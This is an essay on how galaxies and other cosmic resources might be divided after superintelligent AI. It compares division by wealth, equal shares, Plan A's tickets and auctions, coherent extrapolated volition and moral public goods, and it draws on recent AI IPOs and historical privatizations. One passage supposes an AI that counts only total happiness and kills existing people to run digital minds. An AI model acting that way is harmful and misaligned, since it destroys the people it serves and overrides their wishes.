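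If galaxies sold for $250 each, the nurse could buy 100 with the pension, but the founder could buy 400 million, and fifty equally rich founders could buy them all. The price would be this low because most people preferred to spend their money on other things, so the few who wanted galaxies would get nearly all of them. Dividing galaxies in proportion to wealth could therefore give a much more even result than selling them. However, everyone who ended up without a galaxy would have chosen to buy something else, except those who had no money to begin with.

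### Would an old stake keep its value?

Kwa's prices assume that money invested today grows as fast as the world's wealth. Dilution could make this false. When a company issues new shares, each old share becomes a smaller part of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about 1.4 per cent of their shares when the company went public in November 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei's portion of the main class of stock fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per cent, mostly because the company issued so many new shares. The old owners lose nothing if buyers pay full price, since that money goes to the company. They do lose if the company sells new shares cheaply or gives them to managers as pay.

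Some of Kwa's critics think dilution would wipe out any stake in a present-day company over astronomical periods. One adds that wealth always needs managing and tends to end up with the people who manage it. Even if the founder's stake of four million galaxies shrank by only 1 per cent a year relative to the total, it would fall to an equal share, two and a half galaxies, in about 1,400 years, when the first probes would still be well inside the Milky Way. An owner could avoid this by exchanging stock for particular galaxies early on, assuming anyone, including the AIs, still respected the deed.

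Owners of existing capital might also lose their bargaining power. Investors earn a return today because nobody can build a data centre without their money. But somebody who had a small factory that could copy itself from ordinary rock and sunlight, and who knew what to make with it, would need nothing from existing shareholders. Those shareholders could then get a share only through law or force.

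Kwa argues that factions with more matter and energy in the early solar system would also have more military power, so they could insist on their share. Whether this holds depends on how fast the economy grows. If it doubles every six months, a faction with a five-month head start grows by a factor of less than two before its rival begins. If it doubles every two weeks, the factor is nearly 2,000, and a small group that started first could overtake almost anyone.

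### Who holds the large stakes now?

Someone who owns 1 per cent of a company worth $1.75 trillion has a stake worth $17.5 billion, or 0.0035 per cent of the world's $500 trillion in wealth. If 20 billion galaxy shares were divided in proportion to wealth, the owner would get 700,000 for that stake, which is 280,000 times the two and a half that each person would get under an equal division.

This is close to what Anthropic's founders have. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the offering price. Before any giving, each founder's stake is therefore worth about $20 billion, or 1.3 per cent of the company. Asianet Newsable puts the stakes of Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet,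 much higher, at about 14.7 and 13.7 per cent.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26 per cent of OpenAI. That stake was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. SpaceX, which owns another AI developer, xAI, went public in June 2026. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) reports that the listing made SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, the first dollar trillionaire.

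The table converts these holdings at $25,000 per galaxy share.

| Owner | Value | Galaxy shares |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, entire fortune | $1 trillion | 40 million |
| Amazon, stake in Anthropic | $220 billion | 8.8 million |
| Alphabet, stake in Anthropic | $205 billion | 8.2 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, at the 2025 value | $130 billion | 5.2 million |
| Each Anthropic founder | $20 billion | 800,000 |
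| The same founder after giving away 80 per cent | $4 billion | 160,000 |
| One person's equal share | $62,500 | 2.5 |

Amazon's and Alphabet's galaxies would belong indirectly to their own shareholders, so the nurse's pension fund may well hold a sliver of Anthropic.

A founder who gave away 80 per cent would still have 64,000 equal shares, and the founders might not give anything away. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients. Musk has signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites a study of its original American members, whose combined wealth had grown by 283 per cent in 15 years. They may yet keep the promise,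 but so far many have made money faster than they have given it away.

Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. It says that this fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations will together direct about a fifth of its shares to public purposes. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled who will choose the beneficiaries of such plans.

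A charity keeps its claim on the galaxies only if it keeps the stock. If it sells the shares to pay for malaria nets, the nets save lives now and the claim passes to the buyer. American foundations must usually spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel expect returns after full automation to be many times higher, so a foundation could meet the requirement and still grow enormously. Anthropic's fund will be an ordinary company that Anthropic owns, with no minimum spending requirement.

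People can give away shares without necessarily giving up power. Anthropic's founders jointly hold Founder LLC, which has 50.1 per cent of the shareholder votes. World Journal reports that a founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how Founder LLC votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board. Such a founder would be left with about 16,000 galaxy shares if ownership decided the division, but the donation might make almost no difference if power over AI decided it. SpaceX's power also goes beyond its share price, since it carried out an estimated 82 per cent of the world's commercial launches in 2025.

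### Bad owners, and the race to become one

Hubinger's basic objection is that the people who get everything may do nothing good with it. He calls that outcome a moral catastrophe, and says he wouldn't really call an AI aligned if it brought this about. Under a strict rule of ownership, an owner could leave a million galaxies empty for privacy, or fill them with suffering minds, and nobody could object.

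People could misuse equal shares too, but each would control far less. Good and bad uses would probably partly average out among eight billion owners, whereas with twenty owners a lot depends on who they are. On Trammell and Patel's account, the winners would be people who save nearly everything, which doesn't show that they would spend it well. But someone who wants to help people in the distant future also has a reason to save patiently, so the same process could favour altruists over people who want luxuries for themselves.

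Hubinger also objects that people who expect this rule will try to get control of AI systems for themselves and put less work into making those systems safe.

Trammell and Patel advise anyone who starts behind and wants a noticeable share to get into private AI companies and take unusually large risks, because although they will probably go bust, it is their only hope of catching up. They mean financial risks, but people building AI may also be able to take risks with everyone else's lives. Suppose 10,000 people in the industry can each double their stake by cutting a corner, and each cut corner raises the chance that everyone dies by 0.001 percentage points. To each of them, the added danger looks tiny compared with a doubled fortune, but if all 10,000 do it, the chance rises by ten percentage points.

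### The "permanent underclass"

Jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass" are based on the same expectation. The premise is that once AI does all the work, people without capital and their descendants will have no way to earn any, so there are only a few years left to get rich. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes an essay from the blog No Set Gauge in which people in that future explain their importance by saying "oh, my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI".

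*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to an underclass whose members would be rich by 2026 standards but would own no galaxies and would depend on people who did. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell and Patel, and a strict division by ownership would give them nothing.

Scott Alexander thinks the people who worry about this are mostly well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear being merely comfortable while others become oligarchs. He considers that scenario much less likely than two others: AI kills everyone and money is useless, or there is so much wealth that even a tiny fraction of it is plenty. A related reply is that voters can award themselves an income if democracy survives, and that if it doesn't, there is little reason to expect anyone to honour share ownership.

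This is a fair answer to someone who is afraid of being poor, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hubinger, because a selfish person can ignore every future in which money makes no difference. If wealth matters in only one future out of twenty, that person can still decide whether to ask for stock or a higher salary based on that one, since the choice doesn't affect their comfort in the other nineteen. This reasoning is weaker if getting the stock makes it more likely that everyone dies. It is also weaker for people who only want a long and pleasant life, since an equal share would already be enough to run 36 trillion human-sized minds.

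Hubinger also sets aside the futures in which everyone is dead or powerless, but he reaches different advice. He thinks division by ownership is unlikely in the remaining futures because it would require an AI aligned well enough to keep people alive and in possession of their property, but not well enough to do something better with the universe. He thinks someone who cares about their own future resources should pay more attention to the chance of a reward for past social value. An engineer who expects courts and share registers to carry on as usual will disagree and still want the stock.

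## Equal shares for everyone alive

If everyone alive got an equal share, the nurse and the founder would each start with two and a half galaxy shares, no matter which company built the winning AI. The engineer's stock would bring no additional galaxies unless someone chose to sell some of theirs.

The main argument for equal shares is that nobody made the galaxies and nobody owns them yet. Most defences of private property begin with something the owner did. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people could come to own land by working on it, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nobody has worked on a galaxy ten billion light-years away, and a founder who took four million galaxies would not meet Locke's condition. Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), let farmers keep what they had added to the land but wanted them to pay everyone else for the land itself.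 By that reasoning, someone who took a distant galaxy would owe everyone else for all of it, since nobody has added anything to it.

The founder could reply that galaxies were worthless until somebody built the AI that could reach them. That is a decent argument for paying the founder, but it is harder to see why the founder should own every galaxy the AI can reach. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but lawyers disagree about what companies may do, so the law doesn't settle the matter either.

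Equal shares may also be the easiest rule to agree on while nobody knows who will win. Suppose five powers each think they have a one-in-five chance of ending up with everything. If they agree to split it equally, each can expect as much as before, and none risks getting nothing. If they wanted an unequal split, they would have to argue over how much each should get.

Dividing resources equally among five powers would not give each of the world's eight billion people an equal share, though. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, while China and India have about 17 per cent each. An American government that expected American companies to win would give up far more by agreeing to equal shares per person than an Indian government would. So the argument works best if people settle the rule early, before it becomes clear who is likely to win.

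Hubinger rejects equal division mainly because it would make people now alive oligarchs over everyone born later. He also thinks it would give people a reason to spread their ideals and to have as many like-minded children as possible before shares are assigned, though there is little time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away. One of his critics defends equal shares because they let people pursue their moral goals with their own resources. Someone who wants to maximize happiness in the universe can use their own share for that, but can't demand that everyone else do the same.

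### Tickets, auctions and basic rights in *Plan A*

The most developed scheme of this kind comes from the Epilogue to *Plan A* and its supplement on governing space. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, calls *Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the team gives *Plan A* or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

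Nobody in the scenario needs a share of the universe to cover their living costs. By 2036 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, but a "citizen's dividend" has replaced the lost wages. According to Astral Codex Ten, it starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. According to a footnote in the scenario, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s.

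In the Epilogue, claims on space are then distributed widely. A reader in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* describes them as tickets, each worth on average a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxy shares. The Epilogue also describes a plan to set aside a tenth of all resources for people who behaved altruistically, and considers releasing resources in stages over many centuries.

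Galaxies differ in size and distance, so equal tickets don't settle who gets which. The paper proposes auctions for this. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained in 1981 how an auction can serve equality. In his example, shipwrecked people land on an empty island, give everyone 100 clamshells to bid with, and auction everything there. They adjust the prices until nobody prefers someone else's purchases to their own. With galaxies, one person might spend everything on a small one near home, while another gets three distant ones for the same price. But the auction serves equality only if everyone has the same number of clamshells. If the founder can also bid with company stock, wealthier people will get more.

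Owners would have to respect some universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. The article on enforcing AIs by Forethought quotes the supplement's suggestion that every probe might carry an enforcing AI to stop colonists from seizing "space resources that belong to others". The supplement also discusses markets and votes for deciding which other acts are harmful enough to ban. According to the supplement, it may take a superintelligence to work out exactly what the ban on torture covers, partly because nobody can yet say which experiences count as bad in a mind unlike ours.

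Some readers think these rights are far too limited. One objects that equal shares would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out fight over whose values win, and that people fought religious wars constantly until they found that tolerating each other worked better. This second reader expects dogmatic settlers to change their minds within a few thousand years. That would have been a safe assumption in the past, but a third reader points out that believers might soon be able to tell an AI to keep them faithful, and that others might copy them to prove their loyalty. A rule against brainwashing would help, but it is much harder to write than a rule against slavery.

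One of the scenario's authors answers that the Epilogue is meant to show concretely what a solution might look like. This author thinks that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs by that stage.

### What happens when people can sell

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* mainly objects that, after the handout, people in the Epilogue are allowed to sell their claims for assets on Earth, so those with the most assets end up with most of the galaxies.

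At $25,000 per galaxy share, the founder could buy four million shares for $100 billion. Division by ownership would have given the founder the same number for free. Here, the founder would have no money left, and 1.6 million sellers would have $62,500 each. At $250 per share, the founder would need only $1 billion, and the nurse would get $625 for an entire portion of the universe.

The reader who described the tickets thinks there may be too little money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people. Even those with only a mild interest in space would want a good price, and some might keep their galaxies so that the inhabitants could worship their owners.

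*Plan A*'s own figures allow a rough check. If all of today's $500 trillion in assets grew 200-fold, the total would be $100 quadrillion. Suppose eight billion people each receive the 2035 dividend of $1.6 million a year. The cost of buying everyone out then depends on how long a stretch of income each would accept for their galaxies:

- two weeks' dividend: about 0.5 per cent of the world's wealth
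- one year's dividend: 13 per cent
- ten years' dividend: 128 per cent, which is more than there is

So the objection holds if people want something like ten years' income, but not if they would settle for a month's. Economic growth doesn't help the buyers much, since it also makes the sellers richer and less tempted by any given sum. Time helps the buyers more, because sellers would spend the money, often on things made by the buyers' robots, and the buyers could then use it to make further offers.

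A few buyers could build up huge holdings even if most people never sold. If one person in ten sold to a group of 1,000 buyers, each buyer would get two million galaxy shares, or 800,000 times an equal portion. The other nine-tenths would still have what they started with, but the 800 million sellers would have no galaxies to leave to their children.

### Russia's vouchers

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares the scheme to Russia's privatization after communism. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. About 144 million people took one. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that a voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars. Vouchers mostly sold for between $5 and $20, so even at $20 each, all the vouchers together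 were worth less than $3 billion.

When the programme ended in mid-1994, about 40 million Russians owned shares, but a decade later a few people controlled much of the economy. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that 22 business groups controlled about 40 per cent of the surveyed industry in 2003.

Vouchers account for only part of this. Workers and managers got large blocks of shares in their own companies on special terms, and together held about two-thirds of the stock in 1994. Several of the biggest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, which a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented. The government handed over stakes in its best companies as security for loans. A 51 per cent stake in the oil company Sibneft went for about $100 million, and ten years later Gazprom, the state gas company, paid $13 billion for 73 per cent.

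Russians also sold their vouchers in circumstances that *Plan A* is meant to rule out. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, wages often came late, and a voucher could buy food. Someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year can afford to wait. But Russians also sold cheaply because they had no idea what a share in an oil company would be worth, and people in 2040 may know even less about what galaxies will be worth. The supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone can sell, but describes even that as somewhat paternalistic.

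### Shares that nobody can sell

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* goes further and proposes banning all transfers, including thousand-year leases and the use of a galaxy as collateral. American law already stops people from selling their kidneys or signing away their Social Security benefits, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery. The essay would treat galaxies the same way because they determine how long a person gets to live.

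American history offers two rough tests of restrictions like these. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided Native American reservations into family plots, and owners had to wait 25 years before selling. Congress later let officials end the wait early, and by 1934 about two-thirds of the land in those plots had passed to outsiders. The Alaska settlement of 1971 has lasted better. It gave about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new companies, with 100 shares for each of roughly 80,000 Alaska Natives. Congress banned sales of the shares for 20 years, then extended the ban until a company's own shareholders voted to lift it, and shareholders have kept the ban. But people born after the law passed got no shares unless relatives gave them some or shareholders voted to issue more. The person born in 2150 would be in a similar position.

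The obvious objection to a ban is that it blocks trades both sides want. A sixty-year-old nurse with no interest in space might prefer ten years' extra income to two and a half galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* suggests that nearly everyone would probably find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home, but about nine galaxies in ten are too far away to send anything back.

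A ban would also be hard to enforce, because what happens in a distant galaxy depends mostly on the instructions the first probe carries. If the founder pays the nurse to launch a probe with the founder's instructions, the founder largely decides what happens in the galaxy, even though the nurse still owns it on paper. Stopping this would mean checking why people chose their instructions. The enforcing AIs might only need to refuse to uphold such deals before launch, since few buyers would pay much for a promise the seller could break. But a buyer could get around this by paying at the moment of launch.

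A milder rule could let people swap galaxies of similar size but not sell them. Friends could then settle near one another, and nobody could end up with nothing.

Another option is to allow sales and tax the resulting fortunes. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander thinks it pretty likely that voters would lose patience with "immortal unemployed plutocrats" and tax them until their fortunes grew more slowly than the economy. If the tax made the founder's holding grow five percentage points a year more slowly than total wealth, four million galaxy shares would shrink to an equal portion in about 290 years. By then, the fastest probes would still be less than 300 light-years from home, so almost none of the founder's galaxies would have been reached. Like a ban on sales, the tax would depend on voters still having power over the founder.

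### Does a thousandth of the resources mean a thousandth of the life?

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that extra floor space in a mansion soon stops mattering, but extra years of life may not. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times the negentropy of one, so a person with a thousand galaxies would live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. The essay adds that poor people in rich countries rarely starve now but still die because they lack housing or ration their medication, and it predicts new kinds of deaths from poverty after the singularity.

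This is a serious argument, but it doesn't work for one ordinary-sized person when the shares are whole galaxies. A mind that uses 20 watts, as a human brain does, needs about 6 × 10⁴² joules to last 10³⁴ years, the earliest date at which protons might decay. Dropping two-thirds of Jupiter's mass into a black hole would release about that much. If protons decay around then, a thousand galaxies would not keep the founder alive any longer than one would keep the nurse. If protons never decay, fuel could become the limit again, and a share one-thousandth the size would then last one-thousandth as long.

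Accidents are a more immediate danger than running out of fuel, but protecting against them takes little matter. Suppose a person keeps ten backups far apart, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction per century, and replaces any that are lost. If no single disaster can destroy all the backups, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10³⁰. Two more backups reduce it to one in 10³⁶.

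The argument works much better for very small holdings. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander tells worried readers that Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so their worst case is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". A body with the mass of our Moon, used as fuel in the same way, would run one human-sized mind for about 6 × 10²⁹ years. That is well short of 10³⁴, so a second moon really would double the owner's life. (Alexander's moon is a stingy guess. A tenth of one Anthropic founder's 800,000 galaxy shares would give everyone alive about 180,000 stars.)

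It also works for people who care about how much they experience rather than how many calendar years they live. At a given efficiency, a mind that runs a thousand times faster uses a thousand times the power, so a joule produces the same amount of thought at any speed. Someone who wants to think faster, or exist as billions of people, gets a thousand times as much from a thousand galaxies as from one.

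### Enough, equality and priority

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it doesn't matter morally whether some people have more than others, as long as everyone has enough. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of something to survive, and there are only forty units. With an equal split, everyone gets four and dies, while an unequal split can save eight. By "enough" Frankfurt meant a level at which it is reasonable for a person to be content with having no more, not just enough to survive.

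On Frankfurt's view, a nurse with one galaxy has no complaint about a founder with four million. A person who longs to be a trillion people might not feel content with one galaxy, but Frankfurt could ask whether that is a reasonable thing to need. His view also has the awkward implication that if everyone already had enough and a thousand unclaimed galaxies turned up, it wouldn't matter whether they all went to the founder or to everyone else. Many people who care little about inequality would still think it mattered somewhat.

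In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit, another philosopher, separated two ideas that people often confuse. The first is that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Parfit raised what is now called the levelling-down objection to this view. If the founder's galaxies fell into a black hole and nobody gained anything, the gap would close, and anyone who holds this view would have to call the loss an improvement in at least one respect. The second idea is to give priority to the worse off, so that helping people matters more the worse off they are, whatever anyone else has. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

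He also imagined a world in two halves that know nothing of each other. In the first outcome, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200; in the second, everyone is at 140. Someone who prefers the second outcome because it is equal has to explain why a gap that nobody can notice is bad. Something like Parfit's case will arise once groups of galaxies have lost contact with one another. Priority for the worse off doesn't depend on contact, so the people at 100 would have the same claim to help as before, even though nobody could send it.

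Parfit acknowledged that some people object to inequality only when it arises unfairly. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* seems to make mostly this kind of complaint when it objects to fixing shares according to people's wealth in one decade. Neither the black hole example nor the point that everyone would be rich addresses that complaint.

The size of the complaint depends on how much good extra resources do. The table compares a linear scale, on which twice the resources are worth twice as much, with a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase adds one point. Both scales start from two-thirds of Jupiter, which is enough for one human-sized mind until protons might decay. Galaxy shares include only the galaxies' stars.

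| Holding | Linear value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| A moon | 0.00006 | −4.2 |
| Two-thirds of Jupiter | 1 | 0 |
| One galaxy share | 15 trillion | 13.2 |
| An equal portion (2.5 shares) | 36 trillion | 13.6 |
| A thousand galaxy shares | 15 quadrillion | 16.2 |
| The founder's four million | 58 quintillion | 19.8 |

On the logarithmic scale, going from one galaxy to a thousand adds three points, less than going from a moon to two-thirds of Jupiter. On the linear scale, a person with one galaxy has 99.9 per cent less than a person with a thousand.

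The comparison reverses when we add up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose 1,000 buyers end up with nearly everything and everyone else has a moon. On the linear scale the world's total barely falls, because the buyers gain what the others give up. On the logarithmic scale each buyer gains 6.9 points, while each of eight billion others loses 17.8. So someone who thinks that years of life rise in proportion to resources can complain of a huge personal loss, but not that the universe contains less life as a result. Someone who thinks extra galaxies hardly matter to anyone has an excellent reason to want equal shares, even though their personal complaint is small. Giving priority to the worse off supports equal shares on the linear scale too, because an extra year of life for the nurse then counts for more than the founder's quadrillionth year.

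The two scales also explain why people would sell. Someone with logarithmic tastes would lose one point by selling nine-tenths of an equal share, and a better life on Earth might easily make up for that. A buyer with linear tastes values the same galaxies far more. A ban on sales would make both worse off by their own standards. It would mainly protect people who misjudged what they were selling, and children who would otherwise inherit nothing.

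However, money paid for a galaxy doesn't make up for living under someone else's control. One critic of *Plan A* argues that beyond a certain point inequality reinforces itself, because people with more can pay for laws that bring them still more. A person with a moon in the founder's galaxy would depend on the founder's goodwill for anything the universal rights didn't cover. It would therefore matter a lot who can change those rights. People who sell their galaxies would keep their say in the rules if every person has one vote, but lose it if votes go with galaxies. Forethought would let people vote to update the enforcing AIs' rules but leaves open who gets a vote.

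## Allocation by what does the most good

Equal shares would leave nearly everything to the tastes of whoever was alive at the time. Suppose one way of using a galaxy does 100 times as much good as the usual ways, and one owner in a hundred picks it. The average galaxy then does only about twice as much good as one used in the usual ways (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99). If an aligned superintelligence put every galaxy to the best use, the average would be 100 times as much. Gaps this large may be realistic. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks the step from today's world to an ordinary person's idea of utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures people could achieve.

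The rule also ignores when people were born, which nobody earns. People who didn't know whether they would be born early or late would be unlikely to agree to give everything to the early ones, though how much weight later people should get is a separate question. Hubinger says the rule is close to what he would ideally want. The rule gives nobody a reason to acquire AI stock before the singularity, but it also doesn't reward anyone for being useful.

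### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI would need a definition of "good" that it could act on. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should derive one from people's wishes, corrected for their mistakes. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A hasn't really helped him.

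The AI starts with a model of each living person's mind, as detailed as necessary, and whatever it knows about the world. From these, it predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had matured further alongside everyone else. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely wishes he were free of hatred, the AI doesn't count the killing among Fred's wishes.

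It then looks for wishes that agree. This is not a simple majority vote: a weak, confused preference among 60 per cent of people could lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. People would need less agreement to rule something out than to make it happen. (Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the AI shouldn't start out bound by such rules, because they might make it too hard for people to replace them with better ones.)

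Where people's wishes don't agree, the AI leaves the matter open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would object to that, but would leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree on them. If the AI found no agreement on anything, it would shut down safely.

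Yudkowsky intended this process as a starting point, from which the AI would find out what people would want to replace it with. That could be a constitution, a different AI or something nobody has thought of. The process therefore doesn't specify who gets which galaxy, and it could end in equal shares or even in a bonus for founders. Hubinger groups it with allocation by what does the most good, but the two could lead to different allocations if living people, even after all that reflection, preferred to keep the galaxies for themselves.

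### No extra weight for the builders

Yudkowsky calls the programmers building a superintelligence "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. If al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build one and feared getting it wrong, he would advise them to consult everyone's corrected wishes rather than write in their own beliefs. They would presumably want him to do the same, so he follows that advice himself.

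He also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the starting point. If every company would run the same process, the founder and each rival would supply one mind in eight billion, no matter who won. But this makes a race less intense only if the rivals believe the winner will run that process.

Arbital defends including only "people who are still alive" as a simple rule that most people could accept. The dead can't withdraw their support, and if the living care about animals or future people, the AI will take that into account. Small children and isolated tribes have no political power either, but they will have to live in the resulting future, and leaving them out would be rotten.

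A commenter on the Arbital page objects that equal weights would massively cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter suggests that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. This is a strong point about people who already hold power, since the founder would be giving up a great deal. But once anyone gets extra weight, the rich can ask for weight by wealth and parents for weight by number of children, and the parties may start racing while they argue.

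Arbital's version gives early contributors a collective veto, to guard against the possibility that 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would want rights for themselves and permission to create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would work out the wishes of everyone who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and use them only to approve or reject the general result. After a rejection, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's thinking that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. After a second rejection, it would shut down.

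The contributors would get no galaxies for this and couldn't amend the result, but they could still block what everyone else wanted, which is a lot of power for a small group. Arbital tries to limit that power by having the AI disregard any hope of getting a better deal by refusing.

### What existing people could lose

Under a strict rule of doing the most good, the nurse could lose their life as well as their two and a half galaxy shares. The 20 watts that run a human brain could run nearly seven million minds of similar capacity at Landauer's limit, even at today's background temperature. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds whose claims to resources would be far stronger than any human's. If the AI counted only total happiness, it would kill the nurse and use the resources that had kept them alive to run digital minds. A selfish person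 who expected this would have a strong reason to stop anyone from adopting the rule.

Sparing everyone would take a tiny share of resources. Setting aside two-thirds of Jupiter's mass per person, enough for one very long life, would use about one part in 36 trillion of the reachable stars. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise of this sort, in which digital minds get the vast majority of resources and humans keep some. But a strict maximizer would want even the last 36-trillionth, so the rule would need an explicit exception.

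Coherent extrapolated volition offers more protection, because it is based on the wishes of living people, nearly all of whom would object to being killed. But they might still dislike the result. Yudkowsky is sure that something about the future would horrify people today. He suggests, for instance, that everyone might be forced to become a digital mind.

### "Pay for it out of your own share"

The critic of Hubinger who defends equal shares isn't a utilitarian, and thinks that making others give up resources for utilitarian ends would end cooperation and invite retaliation. If one person in a hundred wanted to maximize happiness, an equal division would give those people 200 million galaxy shares together for that purpose.

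A utilitarian can answer that the critic has assumed what is in dispute, namely that the living already own the galaxies. If nobody made them, being alive in the right decade seems a weak claim. But the critic can reply that utilitarians didn't make them either, and it isn't obvious why their theory should decide. (The rule of most good need not be utilitarian. "Good" could include freedom, fairness or keeping promises, but then people would have to agree on how much each counts.)

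### One mistake, everywhere

In the earlier example, if the AI has a 1 per cent chance of identifying the use of galaxies that does 100 times as much good, the average result is the same as if 1 per cent of owners picked it. So on average, the AI does better whenever it is more likely to be right than a randomly chosen owner, and a superintelligence probably would be.

Putting the AI in charge is much riskier, though, because there is a 99 per cent chance that no galaxy goes to the best use. If eight billion owners choose separately, about 200 million galaxies almost certainly will. Someone who mainly wants to avoid losing everything could reasonably prefer the owners even if the AI had better odds.

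MacAskill thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. Better advice might not settle which futures are best. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse compare people's moral views to walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who ended up wanting to maximize happiness would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

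Yudkowsky designed his proposal with this danger in mind. If the ancient Greeks had written their values into a superintelligence, it might have optimized for glorious deaths in battle, according to Arbital. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, so he leaves them for the process to discover. But then a majority could vote for something terrible. His main suggestion for preventing this is a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the result and answers only yes or no.

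People alive now may never agree to hand over the galaxies. A guaranteed long life might satisfy a nurse, but a founder who expects four million galaxy shares and wants to fill them with copies of the founder would be giving up nearly everything. It might be easier to let people keep their shares and help them find better ways to use what they own.

### Owners who fund what they all value

Suppose 1,000 owners each value a unit of resources at 1 if it is spent on their own project and at 0.01 if it is spent on something they all care about, such as happy new civilizations. An owner who gives one unit alone loses 1 and gains 0.01, so nobody gives. If all 1,000 agree to give one unit each, every owner loses 1 and gains 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. They would all do best by agreeing to give everything, even though each of them values a unit spent on their own project 100 times as much as one spent on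 the shared good.

Paul Christiano uses the term "moral public good" for something like this, which many people want to exist for moral reasons but no one wants enough to fund alone. Suppose each of *N* owners values a unit spent on the shared good at *m* times a unit spent on their own project. A joint agreement to contribute is then worthwhile for them whenever *mN* is more than 1. Here *m* is 0.01, so the agreement needs more than 100 owners. If fifty founders owned everything, each unit given would return only 0.5, and they would turn the deal down. With eight billion owners, each unit would return 8 even if *m* were only a billionth, so they would accept.

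Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get* (2026) works through a more realistic case, in which the world has $100 trillion to spend. People first want basic comforts, and each additional comfort matters less to them. After that they want copies of themselves, and they care only slightly about the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
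|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly everything | nothing |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, by agreement | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

Whatever early contributors deserve, one reason to spread ownership widely is that billions of mildly altruistic owners could agree to spend almost all of the universe's resources on something they all value. A few founders with the same tastes would keep those resources for their own projects.

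The result depends on what people want. If they always give away a fixed fraction of their wealth, however much good it does, an agreement changes nothing, and Forethought notes that many people behave roughly like this today. If people can't coordinate, spreading ownership can reduce giving, because one very rich person may run out of personal wants and give the rest away, while billions of people sharing the same wealth would spend it on personal wants.

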